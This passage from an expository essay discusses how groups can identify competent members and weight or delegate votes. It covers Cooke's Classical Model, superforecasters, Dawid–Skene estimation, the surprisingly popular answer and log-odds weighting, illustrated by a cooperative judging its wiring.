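where N is the number of seed questions, s_k is the share of true values that fell in range k, and p_k is the share that should have. The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a T at least this large by chance. An expert's weight is this score multiplied by a measure of informativeness, which is higher for narrower ranges. Experts whose calibration falls below a cut-off get no weight.

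The calibration score drops steeply as errors accumulate. Suppose two experts each answer 20 seed questions, and the true values inside and outside their limits are split evenly above and below their middle values. An expert with four true values outside the limits scores 0.62, while one with eight outside scores about 0.006. If their ranges are equally narrow, the first expert gets about 100 times the weight of the second, so the method can come close to choosing a single person.

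*Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) reviewed 49 studies in which 530 experts answered 580 seed questions. About three quarters of the experts would fail a calibration test at the 5% level, although all of them had passed a check of their credentials. To see whether performance weights carried over to new questions, the researchers set the weights using 80% of the seed questions in each study and scored the combined estimates on the other 20%, averaging over many ways of splitting the questions. Performance weights beat equal weights in 42 of the 49 studies, and the product of calibration and informativeness was on average 1.63 times as high with performance weights.

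This gain came entirely from narrower ranges. On the held-back questions, the performance-weighted estimates were slightly less well calibrated than the equally weighted ones, with average calibration scores of 0.43 and 0.54 respectively. Performance weighting helps less if someone only wants a best guess. The middle values from equal weighting were about 13% further from the truth than those from performance weighting, and this comparison apparently used the same questions that had set the weights.

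Cooke and colleagues also tested whether the differences between experts were due to chance. They shuffled the answers to each question among the members of a panel, 1,000 times per study, to create imaginary experts with no consistent ability. If some real experts are consistently better, shuffling mixes other people's errors into their records, and the panel's average calibration score falls. In 20 of the 49 studies, the real panel's average was higher than in 95% of the shuffled versions. Chance alone would produce two or three such studies. Some of the differences in skill are therefore real, though the researchers estimate that about a fifth of the panels may have had no consistent differences.

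Finding the right individuals is harder than showing that they exist. In a study of ice sheets with 20 experts and 16 seed questions, Cooke and colleagues set the experts' weights using 13 questions at a time, for all 560 possible sets. Eight experts received weight in at least one set, and for seven of them the weight ranged from zero to 100%, depending on which three questions were left out.

Adding more questions of the same kind may not solve this. If the seed questions are about the same indicator in several regions, one unexpected event can make a good expert wrong on all of them. Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, estimates that in three social science studies, 18 to 21 related questions carried only as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones. In Calleo's model, when every pair of questions has a correlation of at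 least 0.25, the questions carry no more information than about 15 independent ones, however many the group asks.

### Do good forecasters stay good?

Forecasting tournaments test people on many more questions. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) analysed more than 150,000 forecasts that 743 people made about 199 world events over two years. Atanasov and Himmelstein collected results on how well a forecaster's record on one set of questions predicts their record on another. These results come from this and other tournaments, and from Philip Tetlock's earlier work on political experts.

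| Record | Later or separate record | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on a random half of a forecaster's questions | Accuracy on the other half | 0.75 |
| Rank in a polling tournament | Rank in the next season | 0.37 and 0.44 |
| Earnings rank in a prediction market | Rank in the next season | 0.25 and 0.18 |
| Calibration on short-term questions | Calibration on long-term questions | 0.53 |
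| Calibration within an expert's specialty | Calibration outside it | 0.39 |

The first correlation is surprisingly high for halves that averaged only about 21 questions each. In the cooperative, two tests of 21 yes-or-no questions would correlate at only about 0.18. Probabilities carry more information than yes-or-no answers, and the forecasters could update theirs as news came in, so their scores probably also reflected differences in effort. A random split also keeps the period and the mix of topics the same in both halves, so the lower correlations between seasons are a better guide for a group that wants to know who will be right next year.

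A forecaster's past record still predicts accuracy far better than most other evidence of expertise. In Atanasov and Himmelstein's own analysis of 515 forecasters, accuracy on one set of questions had a correlation of 0.74 with accuracy on another. Scores on a test of political knowledge had a correlation of 0.10 with accuracy, and neither an advanced degree nor self-rated expertise had any noticeable relationship with it.

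The Good Judgment Project used such records to choose its "superforecasters", the top 2% of forecasters after a season of more than 100 questions. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* reports that about 70% of them kept their status the following year, though with some regression to the mean. If luck alone decided who reached the top 2%, only about 2% of them would reach it again. *Book Review* (2016), which discusses Tetlock's book on the project, gives a year-to-year correlation of 0.65.

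According to *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions*, the superforecasters stayed highly accurate for two years in a row. But the project had also put them into elite teams, where they could learn from one another, so their later results combine the effects of selection and teamwork. A group that only selects its best forecasters shouldn't expect to do as well.

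### Selecting people to compare faces

In *Improving face identification with specialist teams* (2018), Balsdon, Summersby and colleagues measured the effect of selection without adding training or teamwork. They gave 114 students a task that Australian passport officers do at work. For each of 80 applicants, the students compared a photograph with four similar faces that software had picked from a database, and judged whether any of the four was the same person. The students also took two standard tests of face recognition, and a week later they repeated the passport task with new faces.

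The students as a whole got 70.5% of the second set right. Those who had scored at least one standard deviation above average across the first week's tests got 77.9% right, and all those who had scored above average got 75.3%. Selection helped, but many of the selected students scored below the whole group's average on the second set.

The best predictor of success on the passport task was performance on the same task a week earlier, with a correlation of 0.60. The two standard tests had correlations of 0.41 and 0.46, and a 20-item questionnaire about how well students recognised faces in daily life also had a correlation of 0.41. Self-assessment was therefore somewhat informative here, perhaps because people get regular feedback on whether they have recognised someone, and the students had little to gain by overstating their ability.

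### The best member or several good ones

A group that has test scores can rely on its top scorer or combine the judgments of several high scorers. Suppose that 100 members take the 40-question test described above, and that their competences average 0.6 with a standard deviation of 0.05. The top scorer will typically answer about 83% of the questions correctly, but their expected competence after shrinkage is about 0.67. The top five have an average expected competence of about 0.65. If their errors are independent, a majority vote among them will be right about 77% of the time.

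Even five members picked at random would be right 68% of the time, slightly more often than the top scorer. If the top five always made the same mistakes, they would be right about 65% of the time, so the group has little to lose by choosing them over the winner and potentially much to gain. (All 100 members voting directly would do better still if every error were independent, so this comparison only helps a group that has already decided to rely on a few people.)

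The answer can change when a group has one outstanding member. *Combining independent decisions increases diagnostic accuracy of reading lumbosacral radiographs* (Kurvers, de Zoete and colleagues, 2018) studied 13 professionals who had each checked 300 lower-back X-rays for serious abnormalities, and 14 who had each read 100 magnetic resonance images. For every group of three who had read the same images, the researchers identified the best reader on a random 70% of the images and compared that reader with the group's majority on the other 30%. They repeated this 500 times.

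Each reader's accuracy score was the share of abnormal images the reader caught plus the share of normal images the reader cleared, minus 1. A perfect reader scores 1, and one who guesses scores 0. The majority tended to be more accurate than the best reader when the average gap between the three readers' scores was below 0.17, and less accurate when the gap was larger. Readers with scores of 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5 have an average gap of 0.13, so a group should combine their judgments. With scores of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.4, the average gap is 0.27, so the group should rely on the reader who scored 0.8.

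The threshold of 0.17 may not hold elsewhere, because abnormalities were more common in these images than in normal practice and the same few readers appeared in many of the groups. But the pattern matches the earlier result for pairs of observers, who gained from working together mainly when they were about equally able.

Balsdon and colleagues compared the benefits of selecting high scorers and averaging several people's ratings in a face-matching task. They measured the probability that a matching pair of faces got a higher rating than a non-matching pair, which was 0.873 for the average student. Averaging the ratings of three randomly chosen students raised it to 0.941, and averaging those of three high scorers raised it to 0.963. Averaging therefore helped more than selection, but doing both worked best. Adding more people stopped helping at around eight.

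In Cooke's studies, performance weighting scored 2.0 times as high as equal weighting on held-back questions where it gave one expert all the weight, and 1.4 times as high elsewhere. The method is most likely to give one person all the weight when that person is far better than the rest, so these results fit the radiograph study and don't show that a single expert is usually best. Most groups won't know whether they have such a member until they have run a long test. *Crowd Prediction Systems* (2024) found that the benefits of elite forecasters hold in both prediction markets and polls, and recommends that organisations find and use small, select crowds of forecasters.

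Selected people may also think more alike than the rest of the group, which reduces the benefit of combining them. In *Can individual subjective confidence in training questions predict group performance*, Shirasuna and Honda (2023) asked roughly 150 people which of two countries various cities are in. On new questions, two people drawn from the 15 who were most confident about a single earlier question gave the same answer 57.3% of the time, compared with 52.5% for pairs drawn from the full range of confidence. Some of this agreement may be because confident people were right more often. Groups of the most confident people usually did best on new questions, but a single training question was a poor basis for choosing them, and five worked noticeably better.

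### When a good record misleads

A record may be too short because few questions have been settled. The cooperative might learn within a day whether a repair worked, but only after ten years whether the cable was safe. If it scores only the questions that settle quickly, it will select people who are good at those. The correlation of 0.53 between experts' calibration on short-term and long-term questions suggests that a record on short-term questions is useful but far from enough.

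A record from another subject is even weaker evidence. A member who has been right about the roof, the boiler and the drains may know nothing about wiring. Political experts' calibration within their specialty was only loosely related to their calibration outside it. Even tests of the same general skill became less predictive when the task changed from recognising standard faces to checking passports. *Studying the “Wisdom of Crowds” at Scale* compared crowds with individuals across many subjects and found that the crowd did at least modestly better than average on every question, while even the best individuals sometimes did badly.

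Tests can also be so easy that too many people get top marks, as happened with the knowledge test in the election study by Rutchick and colleagues. Both of the standard face tests that Balsdon and colleagues used were also too easy to separate the most able people. A harder test would help, as would a scoring model that gives more weight to the questions that best separate strong members from weak ones.

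Finally, conditions can change between the test and the vote. A member may have learned to judge wiring by the condition of the sockets, and have a good record in buildings where old sockets go with old cable. That record would not predict their accuracy in a building where a previous owner had replaced only the sockets. Incentives can change too. The electrician who hopes for the rewiring contract has no reason to lie about 40 flats that an inspector has already judged. He or she could get the top score by answering honestly, then vote dishonestly on the cooperative's own building.

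## Choosing experts when no correct answers are known

The cooperative could score its 40-flat test only because an inspector had already passed or failed every flat. Without the inspector, nobody would know the correct answers, but the members could still judge all 40 flats and compare their judgments. Under the right conditions, the pattern of agreement shows who is more competent.

### Agreement with other members

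Two members agree on a yes-or-no question when both are right or both are wrong. If their errors are independent, members i and j agree with probability

p_i · p_j + (1 − p_i)(1 − p_j) = 1/2 + 2(p_i − 1/2)(p_j − 1/2).

Someone who guesses has a competence of one half, which makes the last term zero, so they agree with each other member half the time. For anyone else, the rate of agreement depends on how competent the other members are.

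| Competence of the others | A member with competence 0.8 agrees with them | A member with competence 0.6 agrees with them |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 56% | 52% |
| 0.45 | 47% | 49% |

A more competent member agrees with the others more often if they are right more than half the time, but less often if they are usually wrong. The others were usually wrong in the house with new sockets on old cable, where four members had a competence of 0.4 and the best had 0.45. The best member would agree with the rest 51% of the time, and each of the rest would agree with their peers about 52% of the time, so choosing delegates by agreement would rank the best member last.

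The gap of four percentage points is small compared with the 20 points by which an answer key would separate the same two members, but averaging over many peers removes most of the noise. With an answer key, the group needs about 16 questions for a 90% chance of ranking the 0.8 member above the 0.6 member. If it can only compare them with one peer of competence 0.6, it needs about 450 questions. With four such peers it needs about 125, and with 100 it needs about 21. A large group with independent errors can therefore do almost as well without an answer key.

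Kurvers, Herzog and colleagues (2019) derived this rule in *How to detect high-performing individuals and groups* and tested it on four data sets. They measured each person's "decision similarity", the share of questions on which that person agrees with another person in the group, averaged over all the others.

| Task | People | Questions | Correlation of similarity with accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
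| Breast cancer in mammograms | 101 radiologists | 155 | 0.56 |
| Melanoma in images of skin | 40 dermatologists | 108 | 0.83 |
| World events | 90 forecasters | 94 | 0.84 |
| Which of two US cities is larger | 99 students | 1,000 | 0.84 |

These correlations partly result from measuring similarity and accuracy on the same questions, since anyone who sides with a majority that is usually right will usually be right too. The researchers therefore also selected people by their similarity on up to 60 questions and measured their accuracy on other questions. The selected people did substantially better than average, and 20 to 30 questions were enough to find them.

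However, similarity was correlated with accuracy only on the questions that most people got right. The method relies on experts mostly siding with the majority, so it can't identify an informed minority when the majority is wrong. Delegates chosen this way would be better than the average member, but they would seldom overturn a mistake that most members make.

### Estimating competence and answers together

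With at least three members, a group can go beyond ranking and calculate each person's competence. Let a_12 be the share of questions on which members 1 and 2 agree, and so on for the other pairs. If errors are independent, the agreement formula gives

(2p_1 − 1)² = (2a_12 − 1)(2a_13 − 1) / (2a_23 − 1).

Suppose members 1 and 2 agree on 66% of questions, 1 and 3 on 58%, and 2 and 3 on 54%. The right-hand side is 0.32 × 0.16 / 0.08 = 0.64, so 2p_1 − 1 is either 0.8 or −0.8, and member 1 has a competence of either 0.9 or 0.1. If it is 0.9, members 2 and 3 have competences of 0.7 and 0.6. If it is 0.1, they have 0.3 and 0.4. The group can't tell from the answers which case is real, because reversing every member's answers would leave the rates of agreement unchanged. To choose between the cases, it has to assume that its members are, on the whole, more accurate than a coin flip.

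Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, developed a more general method for patient records, where several doctors take a history and nobody knows the patient's true answers. It gives each member two accuracies, one for questions whose correct answer is yes and one for questions whose correct answer is no. For yes-or-no questions it works like this:

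1. Guess every member's two accuracies and the share of questions whose correct answer is yes.
2. For each question, multiply the share of yes questions by the probability that each member would have answered as they did if yes were correct. Do the same for no. The first product divided by the sum of both is the probability that yes is correct.
3. Use these probabilities to re-estimate the accuracies. If yes is 90% likely to be correct on a question, a member who said yes gets 0.9 of a correct answer. Re-estimate the share of yes questions too.
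4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

The version in *SkillAggregation* (2024) starts with random accuracies between 0.5 and 1, which assumes that members are more accurate than a coin flip.

Members who often choose the probable answers gain influence, and their influence then changes which answers are probable. *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* (Passonneau and Carpenter, 2014) gives an example of step 2 with two categories, the first of which covers 20% of cases. Two people choose the first category and a third chooses the second.

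| Person | Right when the first category is correct | Right when the second is correct | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 75% | 60% | First |
| B | 65% | 70% | First |
| C | 90% | 80% | Second |

The majority favours the first category, which has a probability of only 11%. Even if both categories were equally common, the probability would be 34%, because C would rarely have missed a genuine case. Unlike simple agreement, this method can side with a minority if its members showed high accuracy on other questions.

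Dawid and Skene's method can also beat a majority vote when members differ a lot in skill. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) simulated a pool of five expert and seven mediocre annotators labelling 1,500 items. With three labels per item, the method recovered 88.7% of the correct labels, compared with 85.4% for majority voting. The gap grew to almost nine percentage points in another simulation, where annotators missed true cases more often than they raised false alarms.

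### When members share their errors

The method assumes that, given the correct answer, knowing one member's answer doesn't help predict another's. *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024) calls this conditional independence. Members who learned from the same handbook violate this assumption.

Suppose three members each have a competence of 0.7, but two of them follow the same handbook and always give the same answer. Each of these two agrees with the third member on 58% of questions. The formula for three members then gives both followers a competence of 1 and the independent member 0.58. If the followers use the handbook on only half the questions and judge the rest independently, the estimates are 0.88 for each of them and 0.61 for the independent member. In both cases all three members are equally competent, and asking more questions won't correct the estimates.

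Medical researchers face the same problem when they estimate the accuracy of diagnostic tests without a definitive test to compare them with. In *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models*, Okkaoglu, Welton and Jones (2024) simulated 504,000 sets of results from four tests, two of which tended to make the same mistakes on people with the disease. A model that assumed the tests' errors were independent typically overestimated the share of sick people that those two tests caught, with a median error of 0.094 and errors of almost 0.4 in the worst cases. It also underestimated how often the other two tests cleared healthy people.

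A researcher can check for shared errors by looking for pairs of tests that agree more or less than the model predicts. The most sensitive check that Okkaoglu and colleagues tried found some problem in 74.3% of cases. But it flagged the pair that shared errors only 12.1% of the time, and flagged the two tests that did not share errors 64.9% of the time.

A fourth member in the cooperative shows how this can happen. Suppose this member also has a competence of 0.7 and judges independently. There are now two explanations of the answers:

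- All four have a competence of 0.7, and the two followers share their errors.
- The two followers are always right, and the other two have a competence of 0.58 and share some of their errors.

Both explanations predict exactly the same pattern of answers, so no amount of further questioning can separate them.

Adding terms for shared errors to the model doesn't necessarily help, because the data can then contain too little information to give a unique estimate (Schoneberg, Kreienbrock and Campe, 2021, *An Iterative, Frequentist Approach for Latent Class Analysis*). Okkaoglu, Welton and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Class Log‐Linear Models for Estimating Diagnostic Test Accuracy*, examine statistical priors that shrink such terms when nobody knows which tests share errors. A cooperative can more simply ask its members what they read and whom they trained with.

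### The surprisingly popular answer

The methods so far need many questions. The method in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) needs only one, but each person must both answer it and predict how everyone else will answer. The group then picks the answer that gets more votes than people predicted.

Their main example is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes, probably because it is a large, famous city, but the capital is Harrisburg. Most people also say, correctly, that Columbia is the capital of South Carolina. The table uses the researchers' idealised versions of the two questions, in which people reason perfectly from what they know.

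| | Philadelphia | Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| People who say yes | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of those who say yes | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of those who say no | 83% | 83% |
| Yes vote predicted by those who say yes | 86% | 50% |
| Yes vote predicted by those who say no | 71% | 25% |
| Average predicted yes vote | 81% | 42% |
| Surprisingly popular answer | No | Yes |

The two questions have identical votes and confidence but different correct answers, so no formula that uses only votes and confidence can get both right. In *When Are Two Heads Better than One and Why?*, Koriat (2012) paired people who never met and always took the more confident person's answer. Confidence showed the same weakness described earlier on questions that most people get wrong.

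Predictions of the vote help because people don't know which of two possible worlds they live in. In the idealised example, Philadelphia isn't the capital and 67% of people say yes, but 95% would say yes if it were. Everyone predicts a yes vote between these figures. The true yes vote is the lower figure, so it is below the average prediction, and "no" wins because it is more popular than predicted.

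The same reasoning could help the cooperative reach the right answer about the house with new sockets. Suppose 70% of members judge the wiring modern from the sockets and expect 90% of the group to agree. The other 30% have found the old cable, and they expect 80% of the group to miss it and say "modern". The average prediction is that 87% will say "modern". Only 70% do, so "old" is surprisingly popular.

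This assumes that the informed minority knows it is a minority, or at least that the majority greatly overestimates its own support. If the members who found the old cable thought it was obvious and expected only 10% to say "modern", the average prediction for "modern" would drop to 66%. "Modern" would then be the surprisingly popular answer, and the group would be wrong.

Prelec and colleagues tested the method on 490 items about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and the prices of artworks. It made 21.3% fewer errors than majority voting. The improvement was 48% on state capitals but only 14% on general knowledge, where most predictions were close to an even split and left little room for surprise. The method can help with art prices because majority voting there can do worse than an individual professional. For a work worth $100,000, the average professional had a 30% chance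 of recognising that it was worth more than $30,000, but the majority of professionals had only a 10% chance.

Results for future events are weaker. In the election test described earlier, the method helped mainly when it used people with top scores on a knowledge test. Rutchick and colleagues also tried it on 216 American football games. With all the students, it got 51.4% right, compared with 53.9% for majority voting. With only the students who did well on a football quiz, it got 60.2% right, compared with 59.0% for the majority. With basketball enthusiasts predicting 465 games, it got 67.3% right, compared with 65.9% for the majority.

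The method selects an answer rather than a person, but a group that wants delegates could use the surprisingly popular answers to its 40 test questions as a provisional answer key to score members. Members would need a reason to predict honestly, because anyone can make an answer more likely to be selected by predicting that few people will choose it. Prelec and colleagues suggest rewarding accurate predictions.

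### Predictions that reveal expertise

The predictions themselves can also point to the experts. In the idealised model, a person who gives probability c to the correct answer misjudges the vote by

(1 − c) × (difference between the vote in the two possible worlds).

Better-informed people therefore predict the vote more accurately. On the Philadelphia question, people who answer no misjudge the percentage of yes votes by five points, compared with 19 points for people who answer yes.

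*Whose data can we trust* scores such predictions to find credible survey respondents. The score uses relative entropy, a measure of how far a prediction is from the actual shares. For two options it is

x_1 · ln(y_1/x_1) + x_2 · ln(y_2/x_2),

where x_1 and x_2 are the actual shares of the vote and y_1 and y_2 are the predicted ones. A perfect prediction scores 0, and worse ones score below it. In the house with new sockets, the members who found the old cable score −0.03 and those who looked only at the sockets score −0.15.

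This ranking assumes that the informed minority knows both the subject and what everyone else believes. An estate agent who has heard hundreds of buyers admire new sockets might predict the vote perfectly without being able to judge a cable. An electrician who rarely talks to laypeople might judge the cable well but predict the vote badly.

Martinie, Wilkening and Howe (2020), in *Using meta-predictions to identify experts in the crowd*, use the gap between what people believe and what they expect others to believe. Each person gives a probability P_i that a statement is true and a prediction M_i of the others' average probability. The person's weight is

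|P_i − M_i| / (the sum of these gaps over all members).

Suppose four members say there is a 90% chance that the wiring is modern and expect the others to average 85%. The fifth, who has opened the fuse box, says 20% and expects the others to average 80%. The gap between a member's own estimate and the average they expect from the others is 5 points for each of the first four and 60 for the fifth. Weights are proportional to these gaps, so the fifth member gets 75% of the total. The weighted probability is 37.5%, compared with a simple average of 76%.

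The researchers tested this on 500 true-or-false science statements at five levels of difficulty, with 459 people from Mechanical Turk. They scored forecasts from 0 to 100 and pushed the combined probabilities away from 50%, since averages tend to be too cautious. The weighted forecasts scored 6.2 points higher than simple averages adjusted in the same way. Weighting brought no clear gain on the easiest statements, where most people were probably well informed, or on a separate set of basketball forecasts, where none of the forecasters seemed to be experts.

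The weights depend on the assumption that people with unusual opinions have better private evidence. A member who misread the fuse box and knew that the others disagreed would get the same 75%. The electrician who wants the rewiring contract could do even better by claiming to be certain that the wiring is old and predicting that everyone else is certain it is modern.

### Which failures the group can detect

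A group can find some of its weak members from its answers alone. Someone who guesses agrees with everyone about half the time, which stands out if the others agree with each other more often. Someone who is reliably wrong, perhaps after confusing "pass" with "fail", agrees with competent members less than half the time. Dawid and Skene's method can then reverse that person's answers and use them, though Passonneau and Carpenter warn that it fails if too many members are reliably wrong. Two members who copy each other may also be noticeable in a large group, where many independent members provide a comparison.

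Errors that most members share are much harder to detect. Suppose three of five members follow the same handbook, so they always give the same answer and are right 60% of the time. The other two judge independently and are right 80% of the time. On average, each follower agrees with the other members 78% of the time, but each independent member agrees with the others only 59% of the time. A group that chose delegates by agreement would pick the followers. Their agreement looks like expertise because experts who are nearly always right would also agree on nearly everything.

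*JABER* (2026), a system for checking data labels from people and AI models, uses each new judgment to update both the probability that a label is correct and the probability that the judges share a bias. Asking members to predict each other's answers can also expose a shared error, but only if some of them have noticed it. If everyone in the house blames the sockets and nobody suspects the faulty cable, the predictions will match the votes and won't reveal the error.

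The group then needs evidence from outside its own answers, though it may not need much. By the jury theorem, the majority in a large group with independent errors is usually either nearly always right or nearly always wrong, so opening the wall in one flat would almost settle which is true of this group. Checking the three people who follow the handbook takes longer, because their answers are identical and so count as only one person's record.

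## How many votes to hand to a supposed expert

A group that has tested its members or compared their answers might estimate that one member is right about 80% of the time on wiring and the others about 60%. It then has to decide how many votes to give that member. If the group knew everyone's competence exactly and their errors were independent, there would be a best way to divide the votes. No group knows that much, but this ideal division is a useful standard for judging delegation.

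### The log-odds rule

In the cooperative, four ordinary members are each right with probability 0.6, and an expert is right with probability 0.8. If the wiring is initially as likely to be safe as unsafe and the expert says it is safe, the odds become 0.8/0.2, or 4 to 1, in favour of "safe". Each ordinary member who says "safe" multiplies the odds by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, and each who says "unsafe" divides them by 1.5.

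If three of the four ordinary members disagree with the expert, the odds that the expert is right are 4 × 1.5 / 1.5³ = 1.78, so the group should still side with the expert. If all four disagree, the odds fall to 4 / 1.5⁴ = 0.79, and the group should side with them instead.

Multiplying odds is the same as adding their logarithms, so a vote gives the right answer in every such case if each member's weight is

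log(p / (1 − p)).

Shmuel Nitzan and Jacob Paroush published this result in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations* (1982). *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies* (Shapley and Grofman, 1984) gives the same rule and adds that if one option is more likely to begin with, or one mistake would be worse than the other, the group should keep the weights but raise the threshold above half of the total weight. For example, a cooperative worried about fire might raise the threshold for declaring its wiring safe.

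With natural logarithms, the expert's weight is 1.39 and each ordinary member's is 0.41, a ratio of about 3.4. Someone who guesses gets zero.

A member's weight depends only on that member's own competence, but its effect on the outcome also depends on the other members' weights. Shapley and Grofman describe three voters with competences of 0.55, 0.60 and 0.70, where the best voter outweighs the other two combined and should decide alone. If the weakest improves to 0.65, no voter outweighs the other two combined, and simple majority voting becomes the best rule.

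The weights don't have to be exact. In the cooperative, any weight between two and four times an ordinary member's lets the expert win against three opposing members but not four. The log-odds rule therefore gives the same decisions whenever the expert's competence is between about 0.69 and 0.84.

### Rounding to whole votes

If the five votes were divided in proportion to these weights, the expert would cast 2.30 and the others 0.67 each, so each ordinary member would give away a third of a vote. Ordinary delegation can't do this because members can only delegate whole votes. *When Can Liquid Democracy Unveil the Truth?* (Becker, D'Angelo and colleagues, 2021) points out that the ideal weights may be fractional or even negative, in which case no pattern of delegation matches them.

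The shortfall can be small. With the log-odds weights, the cooperative is right 80.5% of the time, about half a percentage point more than when all four members delegate. *Tracking Truth by Weighting Proxies in Liquid Democracy* (Zhang and Grossi, 2021) gives an example with two voters who are each right 90% of the time and three who are each right 60% of the time. Whole-vote delegation can make the group right 91.8% of the time. The ideal weights raise this to 92.7%, which the group can also reach by delegation if voters may split their votes. Under the ideal weights, the two experts decide when they agree, and a majority of the other three decides when they disagree.

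The best number of whole votes is simple to find when the ordinary members are equally competent and the group has an odd number of members. Suppose the expert already casts w votes and one more member is thinking of delegating. That decision changes the result only if the member disagrees with the expert and the remaining voters are against the expert by exactly w votes. Counting the member's own judgment, the ordinary judgments against the expert then outnumber those in favor by w + 1, so delegating helps only if the expert's log-odds are more than w + 1 times an ordinary member's.

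The expert should cast as many votes as the ratio of their log-odds to another member's, rounded down. An expert with competence 0.8 should cast three votes, and one with competence 0.7, where the ratio is 2.1, should cast two. A member with competence 0.65 should cast only their own vote, even though they are more competent than everyone else.

Members who are less likely to be right have more reason to delegate. The first delegation helps if the expert's odds of being right are higher than the delegator's odds multiplied by those of a typical other member. If the other members each have a 0.6 chance of being right, a member with the same chance should delegate only to an expert whose chance is above 0.69, but a member who would be guessing should delegate to any expert above 0.6.

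### When the expert may be ordinary

All this assumes the expert is as good as the group thinks. The table shows how often the cooperative is right when it treats someone as a 0.8 expert and that person's true competence is 0.8, 0.6 or 0.4.

| Arrangement | True competence 0.8 | True competence 0.6 | True competence 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct voting | 75.2% | 68.3% | 61.3% |
| One member delegates | 79.2% | 64.8% | 50.4% |
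| All four delegate | 80.0% | 60.0% | 40.0% |
| Log-odds weights set for 0.8 | 80.5% | 63.6% | 46.8% |

If the supposed expert is no better than the others, one delegation lowers the group's chance of deciding correctly by 3.5 percentage points, because it replaces two independent judgments with one. Full delegation lowers it by 8.3 points, because it replaces five with one.

Let c be the members' confidence that the person is a 0.8 expert rather than a 0.6 member. One delegation gains 4.03 points in the first case and loses 3.46 in the second, so it beats direct voting on average when

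c × 4.03 > (1 − c) × 3.46,

which means that c must be above 46%. Full delegation gains 4.83 points or loses 8.26, so c must be above 63%.

The first delegated vote brings 83% of the gain from full delegation but only 42% of the possible loss. Going from one delegation to full delegation adds just 0.8 points if the expert is real and costs another 4.8 if not, so it is worthwhile only when c is above 86%. In short, nobody should delegate below 46%, one member should between 46% and 86%, and at least two should above that. (A second delegation already gives the expert a majority, so any more make no difference.)

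In the middle range, all four members have the same reason to delegate, but if two of them do, the expert becomes a dictator. The members would have to agree on who delegates, and they may not manage that if each decides alone.

The same thresholds apply to other kinds of doubt. *Stability of Weighted Majority Voting under Estimated Weights* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2022) shows that when the weights are fixed, the group's accuracy rises linearly with any one voter's true competence. The group can therefore use the average of the voter's possible competence values. A confidence of 46% corresponds to an expected competence of 0.69, and 63% to one of 0.73.

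This standard is hard for a short test to meet. Even the top scorer among the 100 members who took the 40-question test had an expected competence of only 0.67. A typical member, with a competence of 0.6, would make the group slightly less accurate by delegating to the top scorer.

### When the expert is usually wrong

The last column of the table shows the case where the supposed expert falls for something the others tend to notice. A single delegation makes the group about as accurate as a coin toss, and full delegation makes it wrong 60% of the time. If the members think the person's accuracy is either 0.8 or 0.4, they need to be 73% confident that it is 0.8 before one of them delegates, and 82% confident before they all do.

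A competence below one half gives a negative log-odds weight. The group should then count the person's vote for the opposite option, since someone who is usually wrong still provides information. In the table of weights in *Delegation and Participation in Decentralized Governance* (Strnad, 2025), a voter who is right 27% of the time is worth as much as one who is right 73% of the time. Reversing the vote of the 0.4 member would bring the cooperative's chance of being right back to 68.3%, the same as with five members at 0.6.

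Bai and colleagues advise ignoring such voters instead, because a dishonest voter who expects their vote to be reversed can vote correctly to push the group towards the wrong answer. Delegation doesn't let the group reverse a person's vote or ignore it. Members can refuse to give the person their votes, but the person still casts one. If half the buildings are unsafe, the electrician who wants the rewiring contract and calls every building unsafe is right half the time, so the ideal weight for that opinion is zero, however much the electrician knows.

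### Larger groups

Direct voting becomes more accurate as the group grows, while a single expert's accuracy stays the same. In the table, the one expert has an accuracy of 0.8 and each added member has an accuracy of 0.6.

| Members | Direct voting | Expert casts three votes | Expert casts all votes | Competence above which full delegation beats direct voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 75.2% | 80.0% | 80.0% | 73% |
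| 25 | 86.6% | 88.1% | 80.0% | 87% |
| 101 | 98.1% | 98.3% | 80.0% | 98% |

In groups of 13 or more, direct voting is more accurate than the expert alone, even if everyone is certain that the expert has an accuracy of 0.8. In a group of 101, delegating every vote to the expert makes the error rate about ten times as high as under direct voting.

The best number of votes for this expert is still three, and the threshold for the first delegation is still 0.69, because neither depends on the size of the group. But the benefit shrinks as the group grows. The first delegation adds 4.0 points in a group of five, 1.2 in a group of 25 and about 0.1 in a group of 101. A large group therefore gains little from identifying one moderately better member, and can lose a lot by delegating too many votes to that member. *Thirteen Theorems in Search of the Truth* (Grofman, Owen and Feld, 1983) reports the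 same tendency for ideal weights, which seemed to add little to simple majority voting in large groups, though it cites work in progress for this.

Much of this advantage depends on voters making errors independently. Grofman and colleagues consider a group where everyone, including an opinion leader, would be right with probability 0.6 on their own, but each voter copies the leader with probability 0.2. When the leader is wrong, each of the others is right only 0.8 × 0.6 = 48% of the time, so in a very large group the majority will almost certainly be wrong too. Overall, such a group is no more accurate than its leader, even though nobody has delegated a vote.

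The members may also be drawing on the same limited information. In *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?*, Luan, Katsikopoulos and Reimer (2012) simulated voters who chose the better of two options by checking clues one at a time and stopping at the first that separated them. A well-informed voter checked the most reliable clues first, while the others checked them in random order. A majority vote among five or more random checkers beat the well-informed voter when the clues were about equally reliable, but even 100 random checkers did clearly worse when a few clues were far more reliable than the rest. A large group of amateurs might have the same trouble in the house with new sockets on old cable, where one look inside the wall reveals more than any number of looks at the sockets.

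### Weights based on estimates

A group that wants to use log-odds weights has to estimate them. The obvious approach is to put each member's test score into the formula, but a perfect score then gives an infinite weight. Berend and Kontorovich (2013), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, derive a better version for a member who got k of m questions right:

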